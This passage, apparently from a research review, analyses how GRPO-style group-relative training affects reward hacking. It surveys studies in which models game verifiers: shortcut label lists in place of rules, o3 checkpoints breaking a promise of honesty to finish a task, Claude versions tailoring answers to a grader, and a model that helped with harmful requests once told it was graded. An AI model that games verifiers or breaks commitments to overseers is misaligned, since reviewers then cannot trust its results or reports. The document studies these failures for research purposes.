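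Comparing these studies can't isolate the effect of group size, because they used different group sizes on different tasks. Another test would be to vary the number of answers that share a prompt while keeping the total number of answers per step fixed. For a rare hack on unsolved prompts, the calculation above predicts that larger groups will speed up hacking under GRPO and make little difference under mean-centred training. The kind of competition that rewards sabotage would instead do the most harm in small groups.

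### When a small bonus gets full weight

When a verifier gives more than two scores, relative scoring can determine whether a policy hacks. As shown earlier, dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels a bonus's low weight when no other part of the score varies within the group. Suppose a correct answer scores 1 and an answer with only the bonus scores 0.1. In a group of eight with no correct answers, a lone answer with the bonus gets the full GRPO advantage of 2.65. If one of the others is correct, the correct answer gets 2.63 and the answer with the bonus gets −0.11, so whether training encourages the hack depends on the other answers in the group.

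Li and colleagues calculated the outcome of training with groups of eight when no answer can earn both the honest reward and the hack bonus. If honest attempts succeed 30% of the time, mean-centred training settles on honest attempts for any bonus below 0.3. GRPO settled on the hack even with a bonus of 0.001, starting from a policy that hacked 60% of the time and made honest attempts 10% of the time.

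GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation can also favour honest answers. If honest attempts succeed 90% of the time, mean-centred training favours the hack once the bonus exceeds 0.9, while GRPO favours honest attempts for any bonus below 1. Most groups then contain several correct answers, and GRPO penalizes an answer that scores slightly below them as heavily as one that scores zero.

The main language-model runs with a low weight used only GRPO, so they can't confirm the difference between the two formulas. With weights of 0.9 for correctness and 0.1 for a negative answer, the 4-billion-parameter model still solved 61.6% of problems in four attempts, while the 1.7-billion-parameter model fell to 4.0%. Success before training doesn't explain this difference, since the larger model started out solving fewer problems in four attempts (7.6% against 14.0%). When Li and colleagues,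 still using GRPO, gave the bonus only to negative answers that were also correct, the larger model solved 63.2% and the smaller one 49.4%.

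## What trained and released models show

The training experiments mostly changed one thing at a time in fairly small models, but companies train their best models for much longer and on many kinds of task. Studies of those models can show whether gaming happens at scale and when it becomes more common. They show less about the effect of comparing answers within a group, because none of the studies below varied the advantage formula.

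### What developers disclose

Some developers name the algorithm they used. DeepSeek trained R1 with GRPO, and Mistral used it for its small reasoning models. *Ministral 3* (2026) describes three stages of training for these models: imitating worked solutions, then GRPO, then a method called ODPO. The smallest model became repetitive and long-winded in the first stage, so Mistral had it learn from a larger model's probabilities as well, which means that models in the same family differ in training as well as size.

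*How we measure alignment* explains that OpenAI tracks signs of misaligned behaviour throughout reinforcement learning and uses them in deciding whether to continue, change or pause a run, but it doesn't name the algorithm.

The name of the algorithm wouldn't settle much anyway, because whether GRPO creates a contest also depends on the group size and the rewards.

Developers' views of reward hacking have changed since DeepSeek-R1, whose paper Gupta and Joshi cite as an example of the once common assumption that automatic checks are hard to game. By 2026, Anthropic was reporting signs from its own training runs that such checks could be gamed. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) collects several of these. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a verifier would probably check and tailored their answers to it. A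 monitor that reads the model's internal activity found signs of this in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including cases where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, internal activity differed between easy-to-hack and hard-to-hack tasks, and the difference grew during training. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the verifier, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell.

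In another Anthropic experiment, described in Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, Qi and colleagues trained a version of Claude on the worst training environments they could find. The model often cheated on graded tasks. On alignment tests without hacking or grading, it did no worse than the regular model, and it refused to help with a terrorist plot. But it could be made to help with such requests if the researchers told it that it would be graded and put a verifier in plain view. The experiment shows that the choice of training tasks matters a great deal, whatever the algorithm.

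### Listing labels instead of finding a rule

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, looked for one hack in released models. Each task describes some trains and their cars, gives each train's direction, and asks for a general rule that explains the directions, such as "trains with a red car go east." The usual verifier only checks whether the answer gives the right direction for each train, so it also accepts a list of the eastbound trains by name.

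Helff and colleagues told the two apart by renaming all the trains and cars and checking the same answer again. A real rule still works after the renaming, but a list of names fails. They counted an answer as a shortcut if it passed the first check and failed the second. The table covers the 250 hardest of their 1,000 tasks, with one answer per task.

| Model | Trained on verifiable rewards? | Correct rules | Shortcuts |
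|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | Presumed | 3% | 184 |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning effort | Presumed | 44% | 59 |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | Presumed | 23% | 18 |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | Presumed | 8% | 0 |
| GPT-5 | Presumed | 50% | 1 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Yes | 2% | 7 |
| Olmo 3 32B | Yes | 2% | 0 |
| Ministral 3 14B | No | 7% | 0 |
| GPT-5 (chat version) | Presumed not | 14% | 0 |
| GPT-4o | Presumed not | 1% | 0 |

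Some of the shortcuts were plain lists. Others looked like rules but named individual cars, which makes them harder to spot.

Helff and colleagues conclude that shortcuts are specific to models trained on verifiable rewards. None of the eight other models they tested took any, even on the easier tasks. But Olmo 3, which was also trained on verifiable rewards, took none at either of the two sizes tested. One small model, GPT-5 nano, accounts for 368 of the 500 shortcuts across all tasks and models.

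The rate of shortcuts also varied widely among models presumed to have had similar training. On hard tasks where the model found no correct rule, GPT-5 nano took a shortcut about 76% of the time, GPT-5 mini at high effort 42%, and GPT-5 less than 1%. GPT-5 mini went from no shortcuts to 59 when it reasoned for longer, with no further training. Some models may take few shortcuts because they rarely come up with any, or because they rarely need them.

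The table also doesn't compare group-relative training with other methods. Helff and colleagues classify Ministral 3 as a model trained with a judge instead of verifiable rewards, but its reasoning versions were trained with GRPO. If those are the versions they tested, group-relative training didn't produce the shortcut in that model. The zero for Ministral is also weaker evidence than it looks, because only about half of its answers were valid logic programs, and an invalid program can't pass either check.

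Olmo 3 32B and Olmo 3.1 32B allow a closer comparison because they had the same kind of training, but Olmo 3.1 had more of it. Olmo 3.1 took 13 shortcuts over all 1,000 tasks, while Olmo 3 took none. This is consistent with longer training giving a model more chances to discover a hack, but the numbers are small and there is only one model at each training length.

Helff and colleagues tested the cause by training a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model twice for about 500 steps, using the same algorithm and changing only the verifier. When the reward came from the usual check, the score from that check and the score after renaming rose together until about step 250, then separated, ending about 3.5 points apart on a scale of 10. When the reward came from the check after renaming, the gap stayed near zero, so the difference comes from the verifier. The experiment doesn't show whether another advantage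 formula would have made the hack appear earlier or later.

### Sensitivity to what the verifier rewards

Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, call a model reward-seeking only if it represents the verifier and adjusts its behaviour to what the verifier is likely to reward. A model can also take shortcuts out of habit, without representing the verifier at all. A reward-seeking model is hard to identify because it behaves just like an honest one whenever the verifier rewards the intended behaviour.

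They alter what a model has learned about the verifier and measure how its behaviour changes. They fine-tune two copies of the model on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents. In one copy's documents, the verifier rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other's, these preferences are reversed. The documents describe only what each party prefers and never show a model acting on those preferences, because the fine-tuned model might then simply imitate the behaviour it had read about.

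The documents have to describe both parties. In early trials that described only one, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership followed a preference attributed to EU law because it had inferred that the leadership would endorse it. Giving the parties conflicting preferences removes this ambiguity.

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to checkpoints from one OpenAI o3 training run, which was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest and could complete a coding task only by breaking that promise. Each figure comes from about 300 attempts.

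| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when documents said the verifier rewards completion | Broke it when documents said the verifier rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% |
| Later | 87% | 9% |

The documents changed the odds of a broken promise by a factor of about 2 in the earlier checkpoint and about 68 in the later one. Without documents, the later checkpoint broke the promise about as often as in the 87% condition. How often it kept the promise therefore depended heavily on what it had learned about the reward.

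A second set of tests pitted the verifier, users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law against one another in pairs, using harmless choices of coding style such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the checkpoints increasingly sided with the verifier as training went on, while preferences in pairs without the verifier changed comparatively little. This is evidence against the explanation that later checkpoints simply absorb any new information more readily.

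Højmark and colleagues also tested the method on versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b trained to please the verifier, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, it identified the right target each time. In a version trained to cheat on tests, the average shift towards the verifier's preference was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 in the unmodified model.

The effect may not be general. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, whose developers published checkpoints from before and after training on verifiable rewards, and did not find the effect. This suggests that training on verifiable rewards isn't enough by itself to produce it. The o3 and Olmo runs differ in the model, the tasks and the amount of training, so comparing them doesn't show what produced the effect in o3.

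### Why a trait spreads

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* uses the Price equation to track traits in a model's outputs and internal activity that spread without earning any reward themselves. It distinguishes these traits from reward hacking.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) proposes a related framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, which quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more common. The paper tests it on several training pipelines. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to work out when training favours reward-seeking over behaviour that earns reward without any reasoning about it. Its hypothesis is that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely.

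As a simplified example, suppose each training environment has its own shortcut, which the model uses in 10% of its answers there. In another 1% of answers in every environment, the model infers what the verifier accepts and supplies it. Both approaches always pass.

With a single environment, training reinforces the local shortcut ten times as often as the general strategy. With 100 environments, each local shortcut appears in only 0.1% of all answers, while the general strategy still appears in 1%. Training then reinforces the general strategy ten times as often as any one shortcut, provided that learning it in one environment carries over to the others. With ten environments, training reinforces the general strategy and each shortcut equally often. If the general strategy started out ten times rarer, this would take 100 environments. *Physics of RL* finds a similar trade-off, in which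 more variety makes up for a strategy being rarer at the start.

The general strategy prevails because it earns reward in more situations, so none of this requires a contest. The advantage formula could still affect how fast the strategy spreads.

Reward-seeking also bears on the tournament account because a model that predicts what a verifier will reward has some foresight about the judge. Some of the theory's results require contestants to anticipate what others will do, and the answers in a group had seemed to lack any such foresight. Højmark and colleagues did not test whether the model also takes account of the other answers in its group, as a strategic contestant would need to.

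### Comparisons that would isolate the formula

Comparing how often released models cheat can't fill this gap. The AI security company Gray Swan tested models in 25 scenarios where they could cheat. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* adds 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gupta and Joshi cite a separate tool-use test in which 13 frontier models had exploit rates from 0% to 22.3%.

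These differences are large, but the models also differ in their training tasks, verifiers, size, amount of reinforcement learning and safety training. A low rate could come from better verifiers or from later training that suppressed a habit learned earlier. Even if developers fully disclosed their algorithms, that information alone wouldn't be enough to separate these causes. If every developer used group-relative training, there would be no models trained another way to compare with.

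The most direct test would repeat the Olmo experiment by Helff and colleagues with the flawed verifier in every run and change only the advantage formula. The runs could use GRPO, mean-centred advantages or a baseline from outside the group. Comparing them at equal training reward would show whether a formula makes the model more likely to hack or only makes it learn faster. Each of the original runs used 64 GPUs for about 48 hours, or roughly 3,100 GPU-hours. Five runs with each of the three formulas would therefore take about 46,000 GPU-hours, which is a lot for a university but little for a company that trains frontier models.

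Developers who kept each group's rewards from finished runs could also learn something by recalculating the advantages under another formula and averaging them over the answers with a given trait. Suppose one answer in a group of eight passes by listing labels and the rest fail, while in another group four of eight pass with a real rule. Under mean-centred training, the label-listing answer's advantage is 0.44 times the combined advantage of the four honest ones. Under GRPO, it is 0.66 times. This comparison would show how much the formula matters at each step for the answers the model gave, but not where a full run under the other formula would have ended, because different updates would have led to different answers later.

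Useful records would include the group size, the formula, any filtering of unanimous groups and whether rewards depended on other answers. Estimates of the verifier's error rates at several points in training would also help, since its accuracy may fall over time. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that went from rejecting 68% of wrong answers to rejecting 17% as the model producing them grew stronger.

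The method of Højmark and colleagues could test for strategic competition itself. Researchers would fine-tune one copy of a model on documents stating that only the best of eight answers earns a reward, and another on documents stating that every answer above a fixed mark does. If the first copy gave answers of more variable quality, and the difference grew between early and late checkpoints, the original training would have taught the model to respond to rival answers as well as to the verifier. The test needs only fine-tuning, so outsiders could run it on any open model with published checkpoints.
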